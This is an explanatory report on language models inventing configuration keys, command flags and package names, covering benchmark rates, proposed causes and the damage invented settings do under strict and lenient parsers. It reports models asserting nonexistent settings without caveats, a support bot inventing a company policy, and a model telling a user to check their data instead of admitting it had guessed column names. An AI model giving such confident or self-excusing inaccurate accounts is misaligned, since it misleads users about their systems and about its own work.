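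In 43% of the hallucinations, the code would compile and run without an error message, and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false. A lookup of package names or flags would not catch these.

### Larger models and invented software

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretically impossible requests. The hallucination rate for these requests fell from 84% in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in those with at least 80 billion. For requests involving software that does not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, accepted all 22 invented JavaScript and Rust packages.

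Size may not account for all of the improvement, because Dasu and colleagues ran the twelve smaller models in compressed form and the five larger ones at full precision. The gpt-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters also had the same overall rate.

The requests most like support questions about settings ask for fictional build flags, which are options for the compiler. In one of them, 16 of the 17 models treated the invented Rust flag `-Zsecure-runtime` as real. The researchers' example of this kind of hallucination is a build file with the flags `-fconstant-time` and `-fno-side-channels` and comments claiming that they stop programs from leaking secrets through their running time. Each of the 24 types of request has only 6 to 20 examples, too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers draw conclusions only about the broader families. The range of 61% to 88% is therefore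 the best available guide to invented flags, although most of the requests behind it don't involve flags.

MiniMax-M3 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, at 23%, and the highest was 90%. MiniMax-M3 was also the only model that generally did not accept plausible invented names as real, but on 28 of 361 prompts, some of which had a good answer, it reasoned for so long that it never answered. With a much higher output limit, it still failed to answer five of the 28.

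### Could models refuse more often?

The test also had 91 solvable requests, each made by slightly changing an impossible one, for instance by replacing an invented package with a real one. The models wrongly refused these only once in 1,547 attempts, so they seem to have room to be more sceptical.

That result may not hold for obscure software. A real package that does the same job as an invented one is likely to be fairly well known, but a support question may concern a real setting that rarely appeared in the model's training data. A model that treated every unfamiliar name as suspect would sometimes tell users that a real setting does not exist.

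Some evidence suggests that checking a question's assumptions can do harm. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) examines a procedure in which a model receives a question and a list of its assumptions, uses retrieved text to look for false ones, and writes guidance for the answer. According to the paper's subtitle, weak verification of this kind makes general question answering worse. An assistant for administrators would therefore need a reliable reference source as well as an instruction to be sceptical.

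### The wording of the request

Models detected misspelled package names 86% of the time, but they were worse at detecting invented packages whose names had no spelling errors. They treated these as real 94% of the time for JavaScript, 63% for Python and 33% for Java.

The framing of the task also seemed to matter. Each request had one of ten opening phrases, assigned more or less at random. In the 17-model version, phrases that presented the task as routine work had a hallucination rate 21 points higher than those that presented it as a question. The earlier version, with twelve models, gives separate rates, including these:

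| How the request began | Requests | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 23 | 69% |
| Part of modernising a service | 26 | 68% |
| A bare instruction | 30 | 64% |
| At a tech lead's request | 29 | 61% |
| On a deadline | 24 | 59% |
| A quick question | 30 | 52% |
| From someone learning the language | 32 | 51% |

Pressure from a deadline or a manager mattered less than whether the task sounded already decided. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models defer when a request implies someone has already judged the task valid.

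They describe the effect as a change in the wording of "the same task", but each request appeared with only one opening phrase, so the rates come from different tasks, some of which may have been harder. When the researchers allowed for this by resampling the requests, the 95% interval for the 17-point gap in the earlier version ran from 4 to 31 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

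Asking "Does nginx have an option for this?" may well get a better answer than "Which option does this?", but this test can't confirm that because none of its ten phrases asked whether the package or flag existed.

In the full test, differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in results, compared with 15% for differences between models. Thirty-three of the requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models.

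### Limits of the test

The researchers wrote every request to be impossible, so the 54% does not estimate how often support answers in general contain inventions. Nobody knows what share of real support questions assume a setting that doesn't exist. If 5% did, and assistants invented something in 60% of their answers to those questions, they would add three percentage points to the overall rate of answers with an invention.

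The judging is fairly reliable for the main result. One of the researchers labelled 138 answers by hand, and Claude's labels matched the researcher's on the outcome 94% of the time. Claude's mistakes went in both directions, so its total of 47 hallucinations was close to the researcher's 45. But their labels for the type of behaviour, such as whether the model gave a warning, matched only 67% of the time. The share of hallucinations without a caveat is therefore less certain than the 54% figure. Each model also answered each request only once.

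All 17 models are open-weight, so the strongest commercial models may do better. *HalluHard* (2026) tests hallucination in longer conversations but does not measure how models respond to false assumptions. It found that hallucination rates fell consistently from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 in every subject and, in coding, also fell as the conversation went on. In Iyer's test, Claude Opus 4.8 usually made no call when a prompt invited an invalid one, but it had a list of the real tools, which an assistant answering from memory does not have.

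### Evidence from real support

Published accounts of real support conversations include clear cases of invented settings but do not report how often they occur. In a post on the social media site of Panic, a software company, a WordPress customer describes looking for settings to change the appearance of email newsletters, a feature WordPress had advertised. The customer could not find them and wrote to support. An AI support bot replied first and named two settings that did not exist. A later reply from support said there were no settings for this.

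Trend Micro, a security software company, tells customers to be suspicious if an AI answer mentions a menu, feature or setting that they cannot find. Its help page calls this the most common sign of a hallucination but gives no figures. The page also counts features that are missing only from the customer's version, so some of these settings may be outdated rather than invented.

Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, reports a better-known failure that involved a policy rather than a setting. The support bot of the coding tool Cursor told a customer about a company policy that did not exist.

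In a laboratory study, researchers watched people look for menu options that did not exist. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, asked 16 people to complete tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with two assistants based on GPT-4, one of which could draw on the software's documentation. One participant asked how to make a shape move "almost like a zigzag". The assistant without documentation told the participant to select "zigzag" from a list of motion paths, but the list had no such option. The assistant had apparently turned the participant's description into the name of a menu item.

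Experts rated the instructions from the assistant without documentation as 37.5% accurate for PowerPoint and 45% for Excel. The assistant with documentation scored 64.4% and 65.7%, but it also sometimes hallucinated. Khurana and colleagues did not count nonexistent menu options separately. Ten of the 16 participants could not match incorrect instructions to what they saw in the program, and six wondered whether the assistant had described a different version.

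An assistant can also invent a name and then assume that it exists on the user's system. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of real programming chats, describes a model that wrote code using the data columns `Month`, `Day` and `Hour`. The user's file had a single column of timestamps instead. When the user reported the resulting error, the model told them to check that the data had loaded correctly and that the columns existed, but did not say that it had guessed the names. Column names are not settings, but an administrator whose server rejects an invented directive could get the same kind of reply.

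Two studies classify errors too broadly to give a rate for invented settings. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) puts made-up interfaces and shortcuts in the same category of factual hallucinations as wrong timelines, wrong rules and outdated information. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) gives hallucination rates by topic, such as 25.9% for conversations about data, AI and business technology, but does not report how many of those hallucinations were invented settings.

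The closest count comes from writing documentation rather than answering support questions. *DoGBench* (2026) audited documentation that AI agents wrote for software users and found fabricated content in 6.1% of submissions. That category includes invented flags, classes and endpoints, so at most 6.1% of submissions contained an invented flag.

Technical inaccuracies were six times as common, at 36.6% of submissions. One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default for installs and upgrades. That is true of new installations, but software first installed with Helm 3 keeps the old method unless the user switches. The agent explained this difference later in the text, but its opening sentence gave the wrong default.

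## Why are models so ready to invent names that look like settings?

Setting names follow patterns, and many real ones are rare in training text, so a model can often compose a plausible name even when it can't recall the right one. The usual scoring methods probably make this worse, because they give no credit for "I don't know". Experiments on other kinds of questions show that models often have an internal signal that they lack an answer, but answer anyway. Hardly any of this work used configuration keys or flags, so most explanations of invented settings are inferences from related evidence.

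### Names that follow a pattern

Developers build setting names from a small set of parts. Names for upper limits often begin with `max_`, and names for switches often begin with `enable_`. A model that has learned these patterns can put together a name for almost any feature a user mentions.

Suppose a user asks how to limit the number of retries in an imaginary program. Its settings include `max_connections` and `max_clients`, but the retry limit is called `retry_limit`. This table shows made-up probabilities. Each is the chance that the model writes that piece next, given the question and the pieces before it.

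| Name | Pieces and their probabilities | Whole name |
|---|---|---|
| `max_retries` (does not exist) | `max` 60%, `_ret` 70%, `ries` 98% | 41% |
| `retry_limit` (real) | `retry` 25%, `_limit` 80% | 20% |

Once the model has written `max`, the rest of the name is easy to predict, because the user's question included the word "retries". The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so the model is twice as likely to write the nonexistent name as the real one.

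Many of the mistakes in earlier sections fit this account. Li and colleagues saw models add long forms to flags that have only short ones. In Jain and colleagues' example, the invented parameter `LifecycleHookToken` closely resembles `LifecycleHookName`, a real parameter in the same call. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented. Shared naming habits explain this overlap more easily than random guessing does, although the models could have picked up the same mistakes from the same text.

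All of this is inference from the form of the errors. Nobody appears to have compared a program with regular names to an otherwise identical one with irregular names.

### Settings that rarely appear in training text

A naming pattern is most likely to mislead a model that does not remember the real name, so rarity matters. It is also the best-tested of the proposed causes. In the cloud tests, models did far worse on rare functions than on common ones. That is a correlation, but when Jain and colleagues supplied the missing names, most of a small model's errors disappeared. These experiments show that missing knowledge causes many of the invalid calls to cloud functions.

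*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why rare facts lead to errors. Its theorem is about base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict text. The theorem assumes that the training text consists of *N* questions with correct answers, some of which may be "I don't know". Each question has one specific right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the others. Birthdays are an example, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's.

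The singleton rate, *sr*, is the share of the *N* examples whose question appears exactly once with a specific answer. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

```
error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

Here *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. *δ* is the difference between the share of training examples that the model rates as likely and the share of its own output that it rates as likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps *δ* small.

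The singleton rate matters because it estimates the share of new questions that the training data doesn't cover, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the examples concern a question that came up only once, about 20% of new questions will be missing from the data. The model has no basis for answering those, but it has learned that people usually answer such questions with a specific date, so it gives one too. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, but its output would then no longer resemble its training text, and *δ* would be large.

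The theorem gives a useful minimum error rate only for large collections of facts. With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates for each birthday, a well-calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong if *N* is 100 million and at least 8% wrong if *N* is 1 million. If *N* is 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guaranteed minimum.

Settings fit some of the assumptions better than others. Many are rare, but their names are not independent. A model that has seen `ssl_certificate` has a fair chance of guessing `ssl_certificate_key`, so its error rate could be lower than the singleton rate. The number of plausible wrong answers may also be small. With only ten wrong names, the term 2/*E* is 20 percentage points, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. If the only alternatives are `--symlink` and `--symlinks`, the theorem gives no useful bound. A setting can also have several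 right names, because of aliases and versions.

An earlier theorem has a similar problem. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a lower bound on hallucination by assuming that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. According to *Innovation* (2026), a weaker version lets each statement's chance of being true differ from the average by a limited factor. For settings, that factor would have to be large, because an unfamiliar name beginning with `ssl_` is far more likely to exist than a random string, and a larger factor weakens the bound.

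Models' answers to repeated questions also suggest that setting-like names are not arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. But in the study by Spracklen and colleagues, models gave many of the same invented package names every time they were asked, which is more consistent than blind guessing would be.

The theorem therefore supports the general link between rarity and error, but it does not give a rate for invented settings. Kalai and colleagues also argue that writing one word at a time is not the underlying cause, since their result holds for any model fitted to the distribution of text. The retry example is consistent with this argument, because `max_retries` would still be the model's best guess even if it chose between whole names.

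### Bad examples and borrowed names

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, so mistakes would occur even with perfect text. Real training text is worse. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that public Terraform code taught GPT-4o some of the arguments it invented, because that code is full of names that individual projects made up. For example, Terraform users can bundle resources into a module and choose the names of its inputs:

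```
module "network" {
  source             = "./network"
  enable_nat_gateway = true
}
```

Setting `enable_nat_gateway` in a Terraform module call works if the module's author declared an input with that name. The `aws_vpc` resource, which defines a private network on Amazon's cloud, has no such argument, though it has a similar-looking one, `enable_dns_support`. A model that has seen many such modules could easily put the module's input into the resource, where Terraform would reject it.

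Nekrasov and colleagues also suggest that models overgeneralise from one resource to another. For instance, many of Amazon's resource types accept the argument `tags`, and a model may add it to one that does not. Both explanations are plausible but remain conjectures, because the researchers did not examine GPT-4o's training data or test the effect of changing it. Their changelog search does suggest that few of the rejected names were merely outdated.

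Models repeat false statements from their training text, as several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues show. Later training removes some common misconceptions, but it probably does less to correct a wrong directive from an old forum post, which few people would notice.

Models may also borrow names from similar products, as one probably did when it wrote `-P` in place of `--port`. The best count comes from packages, where fewer than one in ten of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages. Even these matches don't prove borrowing, because programmers in both languages use the same words and a model could produce an existing name by chance. If invented settings follow the same pattern as packages, borrowing explains only a minority of them.

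### Scoring that rewards a guess

After the first stage of training, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant. They could then teach it to admit when it doesn't know a setting, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of a flag then gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way, including SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise a model's average score only if it was more than 50% sure.

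Tests of commands differ in how they score invented flags. KaliBench's exact score is the same whether a model invents a flag or omits it, since both commands are wrong. Its F1 score for flags penalizes inventions more than omissions. In the earlier `grep` example, leaving a flag out scored 67% and inventing one scored 50%. A right guess would have scored 100%, so guessing would raise the average score if the model had more than a one-third chance of being right.

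The arithmetic is certain, but its effect on real models is an inference. Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare the names they invented. Training in which the model's code is run should discourage invented names somewhat, because the program rejects them. But if only finished tasks are rewarded, a model that stops and says it does not know the flag also gets no reward.

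Even when a model can search the documentation, a test that gives credit only for right answers still favours guessing if the search finds nothing useful.

### Recognising a product without knowing its settings

Some researchers look for causes inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, and found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises a particular athlete or film. These patterns also affect the answer. According to another version of the paper, the researchers could use them to make a model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent facts about unknown people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

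Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to say it cannot answer, but when a name is familiar, other patterns suppress that default. The model can then make up an answer if it recognises the name but lacks the fact in question. A review of the paper gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of such a name.

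A model can also recognize a name and still get facts about it wrong. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes similar experiments in several languages. In Arabic, the small model Gemma 2 2B placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but strengthening or weakening the recognition patterns still had an effect.

The same mechanism could explain some invented settings. nginx is a very familiar name, so mentioning it in a question might suppress the default refusal even if the directive asked about does not exist. The mechanism would also fit the results for `dotenv-vault-lite`, the invented package with a name similar to a well-known one. This is a conjecture, because the experiments covered people, films and places, and nobody appears to have traced the mechanism for configuration keys or flags.

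### Doubt that does not reach the answer

The tone of an answer is a poor guide to how probable its words were. An assistant can recommend a flag in the same plain sentence whether the model gave it a probability of 95% or 40%. Most of the hallucinations in the test by Dasu and colleagues came without a caveat, but the models may still have had internal signs of uncertainty.

Token probabilities provide evidence of such a sign. Jain and colleagues recorded the lowest probability a model gave to any token in a function's name. Across several code models, calls were much more likely to be invalid when this probability was low. They left out the arguments, where a low probability may only mean that several values would be acceptable.

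This test would miss some inventions. In the retry example, the lowest probability for any piece of `max_retries` is 60%, so a threshold of 80% would catch it. But if the user had pasted in a file full of `max_` settings, every piece of the name might be above 90%. The package names that came back every time presumably had high probabilities too. Later training can also make probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

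Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why doubt often doesn't change a model's answer. They tested ten open models, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of a reply such as "I don't know".

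When one answerable question was paired with one unanswerable question, this comparison ranked the answerable one higher 81% of the time on average, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. But they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41% depending on the model).

Nguyen and colleagues then identified the components of each model that influenced the choice, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favoured answering acted in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result. When the researchers amplified the answering components tenfold, the models almost never declined an answerable question. Amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered. This is experimental evidence that models can answer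 despite internal signals to abstain, but the questions were general and did not involve code.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on API calls. It describes a small classifier trained to predict from a model's final layer whether a tool call was wrong. The classifier was right for 86% of calls by GPT-OSS-20B, 74% by a Qwen model and 73% by Llama-3.1-8B. Asking each question three times and comparing the calls was more accurate, at 94% to 95%.

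The two lower results may mean very little. Judging by the figures for the repeated questions, only about a tenth to a quarter of the calls were wrong. If the classifier was tested on the same mix, a rule that accepted every call would have been right 76% to 89% of the time. Healy and colleagues also counted any difference from the reference call as a hallucination, so many of the errors were probably wrong values rather than invented parameters.

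Other studies disagree about what a model's internal activity can reveal. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes research by Snyder and colleagues in which this activity predicted hallucinations better than token probabilities did. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that it mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. A false answer based on a learned association produces activity much like that of a correct answer. If this holds for settings, an Apache directive in an nginx answer would be harder to detect than a name with no such associations, because the model has learned to connect both products with web servers.

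### Answer formats with no room for "I don't know"

The required format of an answer can also lead a model to invent things. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but left out the text of the replies. The models had to describe the reaction in one of three formats: ordinary prose, a JSON form in which every field could stay empty or say "insufficient evidence", or a JSON form with required fields and no such option. Any concrete description of the replies counted as a fabrication.

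| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models (range) | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

For GPT-5.5, the format clearly caused the fabrications, because nothing else changed. But the third form allowed no honest answer, so the model could only break the format or make something up. Haiku always broke the format and explained why in prose, so the strict form led it to fabricate less. The effect on the open models is harder to see because most of them nearly always fabricated in prose too. Usman's general claim that forms cause hallucination therefore depends largely on results from one model.

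The open models' failure to use the option of not answering is more revealing. In a further test, software forced five of them to follow the form but let them enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty. In 200 answers, they never did either in the three fields that described the reaction. They did so 12 times in a fourth field, about how controversial the post was, so at least two of the models were able to use the option.

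The type of field mattered too. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 cases, it made up the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never made up a quotation, because the quotation field accepted any text and it could write that no quote was available. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

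Telling models not to guess helped less when the form had required fields. It had no effect on four of six models, but Usman ran only ten trials per model in that part of the study.

These experiments show that some models invent values when a form requires them, but not that models invent setting names for the same reason, because Usman's forms supplied the field names. A similar pressure may arise when a user asks for "just the command" or "only the config file", since a command has no standard place for a note that the feature does not exist.

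## What does an invented setting cost the people who act on it?

The harm depends mainly on how the program handles a name it does not recognise. A strict parser rejects the name, and the user usually loses a few minutes to an error message. A lenient parser ignores or stores the name, which can cause a silent failure, in which a change appears to succeed but does not do what the user intended, such as limit what a program may access.

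| Software | What it does with an unknown name | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| sshd, nginx, Terraform | Rejects it | An error message |
| systemd | Skips it and loads the rest of the file | A warning in the log |
| Kubernetes API with field validation off | Drops it | Nothing |
| PostgreSQL, if the name contains a dot | Stores it | Often nothing |
| Git configuration, Windows registry | Stores it | Nothing, or a message that the change succeeded |
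| Many GNU commands | Rejects it, unless it is the start of one real flag | An error, or the effect of the other flag |

### When a program refuses to start

sshd is the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely. Simplified Guide, a tutorial site, shows what happens when its configuration contains the made-up option `NotARealDirective`. sshd prints the file name, the line number and the unknown option, then stops.

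cPanel's *SSH won't start bad configuration options*, a support page for web-hosting customers, describes two typing errors that had the same result. One user typed stray letters into the file, and another put a space in the middle of `PasswordAuthentication`. AI had no part in either case, but sshd treats an invented option in the same way as a typing error.

nginx normally stops at an unknown directive too. On nginx's bug tracker, a user showed a server rejecting the nonexistent directive `not_include`, but another of the user's servers had passed its configuration test with the same line. A missing semicolon can have this effect. If the directive before it accepts several values, nginx reads the unknown name as one of them.

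Terraform checks names before it creates anything, so a user who includes an unsupported argument loses little more than the time it takes to correct the file. On a live server, the harm also depends on how the administrator applies the change. During a reload, nginx reads the new file while the old processes are still serving visitors. If it cannot apply that file, it keeps running with the old configuration, as NGINX explains. A full restart stops the old processes first, so one invented directive can take the site offline until someone removes it.

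A failed restart of sshd can also lock out the person who needs to repair it. Existing sessions usually stay open, but nobody can start a new one. Savola (2001), in *sshd -t to test configuration file syntax?*, wrote to the sshd developers' mailing list that option names changed between releases, and that sshd would not start if the administrator had forgotten to update the configuration file. Savola suggested a way to test the file first, which sshd now has.

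An error can also appear long after the mistake. If an administrator edits a configuration file without restarting the program, the invented line has no effect until the next restart, which may come weeks later, after a security update. By then, the person who deals with the failure may not know that anyone changed the file.

Even a strict parser can contribute to a silent failure. Suppose a script tells nginx to reload a file with an invented directive, and nobody reads the error log. The website stays up, so the administrator may assume the new configuration is active.

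### Programs that warn or store the name

systemd starts and supervises background services on most Linux systems. According to the manual published by Debian, systemd writes a warning to the log when it finds an unknown option in a service's file, then continues to load the file.

Suppose an assistant invents the line `BlockNetwork=yes` to cut a service off from the network, when the real setting is `PrivateNetwork=yes`. The service starts normally and still has network access, and an administrator who does not read the log has no reason to suspect a problem.

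PostgreSQL treats settings differently depending on whether their names contain a dot. An invented name without a dot, such as `max_retries`, stops the server from starting if it is in the main configuration file. PostgreSQL's *Customized Options* explains that the server accepts any name made of two parts joined by a dot. The first part is the name of an extension, or add-on, and PostgreSQL keeps the setting as a placeholder with no function until that extension loads.

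pgAudit is a PostgreSQL extension that records database activity. Suppose an assistant invents the setting `pgaudit.log_all = on` and an administrator adds it to the configuration. If pgAudit is not loaded, PostgreSQL stores the setting as a placeholder, and `SHOW pgaudit.log_all;` returns `on` even though pgAudit is recording nothing. If pgAudit is loaded, PostgreSQL issues a warning and removes the placeholder, because pgAudit has no setting of that name.

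The developers accept this partly because the alternative could be worse. Lane (2023), a PostgreSQL developer, explained on the project's mailing list that a faulty extension setting cannot prevent the server from starting. The server reads its configuration before it loads extensions. If an extension then finds an invalid value, PostgreSQL gives a warning and uses the default.

Earlier in the same discussion, an example on the PostgreSQL mailing list (2023) showed that the checks could be inconsistent. `ALTER SYSTEM`, which saves a setting permanently, rejected the unknown name `foo.bar`. `SET`, which changes a setting for the current session, accepted it, and after that `ALTER SYSTEM` accepted it too. An administrator who saw only the second `ALTER SYSTEM` attempt could easily have concluded that the name was real.

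Git stores almost any key that has a section name and a dot. Suppose an assistant invents a setting to stop people from publishing unreviewed code:

```
git config --global push.requireReview true
```

If someone sets the invented key `push.requireReview` to `true`, Git saves it without a warning, and `git config push.requireReview` then prints `true`. Git accepts unfamiliar keys because other tools also keep their settings in its configuration files. Git's own commands ignore this key, so people can still push unreviewed code.

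The Windows registry, a database where Windows and many programs keep settings, similarly lets an administrator create a value with almost any name. The command `reg add` reports success once it has written the value, but the value has no effect unless a program reads it.

Reading the setting back is a poor test for all three products because it shows only that the program saved the name. The administrator has to check whether the program's behaviour has changed.

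### Flags that match a different flag

An invented flag can also activate a real option with a different purpose. Many GNU programs, which include most of the standard commands on Linux, accept shortened long flags, so a program may treat an invented flag as a real one if it matches the beginning of that flag's name.

Suppose a user wants to replace an old backup, and an assistant suggests this command:

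```
tar -cf backup.tar --remove photos/
```

Suppose a user is backing up photos to an archive with GNU `tar`, and the assistant says `--remove` deletes the old backup before making the new one. `tar` has no flag with exactly that name, but it accepts `--remove` as an abbreviation of `--remove-files`, which deletes the original files after adding them to the archive. The command succeeds and deletes the photos from their folder. The user's only copy is now the one in the archive, and they may not notice until the archive is lost.

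An invented flag can cause this problem only if its whole name matches the start of exactly one real flag. A longer invention, such as `--remove-old`, would produce an error. As an exception, GNU `rm`, which deletes files, does not accept any abbreviation of `--no-preserve-root`, the flag that turns off the protection against deleting the entire file system.

### An invented security field in Kubernetes

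Kubernetes shows most clearly how the same mistake can be obvious or invisible, because users can choose how strictly it checks field names. In this constructed example, a user wants to prevent a container from running as root, the account with full administrative rights. An assistant invents the field `disallowRoot`:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: shop
spec:
  containers:
  - name: web
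    image: shop.example/web:1.4
    securityContext:
      disallowRoot: true
```

A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers. The real field is `runAsNonRoot`, and setting it to `true` would make Kubernetes refuse to start this container as root.

Kubernetes' *API Overview* describes three levels of field validation. Users normally submit manifests with the command-line tool `kubectl`, which defaults to the strict level. Programs that contact the API directly default to the warning level.

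| Validation level | Response to the manifest | Does the pod start? | Is root blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strict` | An error that names the field | No | No container is running |
| `warn` | A warning that names the field | Yes | No |
| `ignore` | Confirmation that the pod exists | Yes | No |

At the lower two levels, the API server drops `disallowRoot` and creates the pod. If the container's image defaults to root, as many do, the web shop runs as root.

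Inspecting the pod may not reveal the mistake. The `disallowRoot` field is missing from the pod's security settings, but an ordinary `kubectl apply` also saves a copy of the submitted manifest in an annotation on the pod. Someone who searches the output for `disallowRoot` will find it in that annotation and may conclude that Kubernetes accepted it.

A user can turn off the check by adding `--validate=false` to the command. Users may be tempted to do this when the strict check rejects a manifest, especially if the assistant repeats that the field is correct. With the check off, the manifest fails without an error message.

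Warnings help little if no person sees them. Controllers, programs that manage parts of a Kubernetes system automatically, use the warning level by default (Kubernetes, 2023). The warning goes to the controller, so an administrator may learn of it only if the controller logs it.

There are two exceptions. Organisations can define their own Kubernetes object types, and some of these keep unknown fields, so the server would store an invented field much as PostgreSQL stores a dotted name. In contrast, Kubernetes' *KEP-2885* (2021), the design document for the three levels, explains that the server-side apply method always checks fields against the schema, unless the schema permits unknown ones. The manifest above would fail under that method even with validation off.

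At the strict level, the user may also need two attempts to find an invented setting. If the manifest has another serious error, such as text where a number belongs, the server reports only that error. The user corrects it, submits the file again and only then learns that `disallowRoot` does not exist.

Kubernetes' developers made the strict check optional to avoid breaking existing programs. Some of those programs may send fields that a server does not recognise, for example because the server is older, and would stop working if the server began rejecting those fields. However, when a server does not reject unrecognised fields, invented ones are harder to notice.

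### Outages and missing protection

A failed restart and a missing protection have very different consequences. If nginx does not start, visitors see that the website is down, and the administrator gets an error message that includes the number of the faulty line. The outage may be expensive for a busy online shop, but the cause is usually easy to find.

The web shop in the Kubernetes example could run as root for years without any visible problem, and the mistake does no harm if nobody attacks it. If an attacker breaks into the container, root access may help them do more damage, and investigators could start out wrongly believing that the protection was on.

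The user may notice sooner when an invented setting is an ordinary one. An invented memory limit doesn't stop a program from using too much memory, so the server may slow down or crash. The administrator might then spend time looking for another cause, because the configuration appears to contain a limit.

The same applies to backups and logs. An invented setting that was supposed to keep logs for a year may go unnoticed until someone needs an old entry, and by then correcting the setting will not bring it back.

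### Are invented names the least dangerous mistakes?

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, software developer Willison (2025) argues that developers worry too much about invented methods and libraries. He uses "hallucination" here only for references to things that do not exist, and treats other faults in code as a separate problem.

Willison argues that an invented method causes an error as soon as someone runs the code. The developer can then correct it or give the error message to the model, and an agent that runs its own code can often fix it without help. He calls this "a powerful form of fact checking for free". False statements in ordinary prose have no such test, so the reader has to check the facts.

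Willison is more concerned about code that runs but does the wrong thing. Such code often has sensible names and convincing comments, which can make a developer less careful. Developers therefore have to try the code themselves and confirm it does what they need.

*Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly says that hallucinations are easier to spot in code than in other text because the code does not work properly or at all.

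Willison's argument holds well for strict parsers. sshd identifies the line with the invented option, and `kubectl` in its default mode names the unknown field. Amazon's Python library would reject `LifecycleHookToken`, the parameter CodeGemma invented, before sending a request. The agent in *ReTerm* also recovered more often from invalid commands and wrong arguments than from other errors, which is consistent with the argument.

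Willison's argument doesn't hold for lenient parsers, because they don't reject invented names, so running the software produces no error. `disallowRoot`, `BlockNetwork` and `push.requireReview` are all invented, but they behave like the mistakes that Willison considers more dangerous.

The problem also exists in ordinary code. In JavaScript, programmers often pass optional parameters to a function as a group of named values, and many functions ignore names they do not know. The built-in function `fetch`, which requests data from a web address, has no `timeout` option:

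```
fetch("https://shop.example/stock", { timeout: 5000 })
```

This code runs without an error, but it does not stop waiting after five seconds. An older version of a library called `node-fetch` had that option, so by this report's definitions the name is borrowed rather than invented, though the effect on the user is the same.

Python checks most names only when it runs the line that contains them. If code for handling a rare failure, such as a full disk, calls an invented method, it may therefore pass every ordinary test and then cause an error when that failure occurs. Willison gives a related warning that assumptions about code that rarely runs have often led to regret.

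Running a command to check it is also risky if the command changes a live system. If an administrator can no longer log in, sshd's error message is of little use. Testing an abbreviated flag such as `--remove` deletes files. Installing a package with an invented name is risky too, because an attacker may have registered that name.

Willison's advice to test the result still works if the user checks the behaviour as well as looking for error messages. For the Kubernetes pod, the administrator could check which account the program runs under, or try to start a container as root and confirm that Kubernetes refuses. This takes longer than waiting for an error, and the user has to know what correct behaviour looks like.

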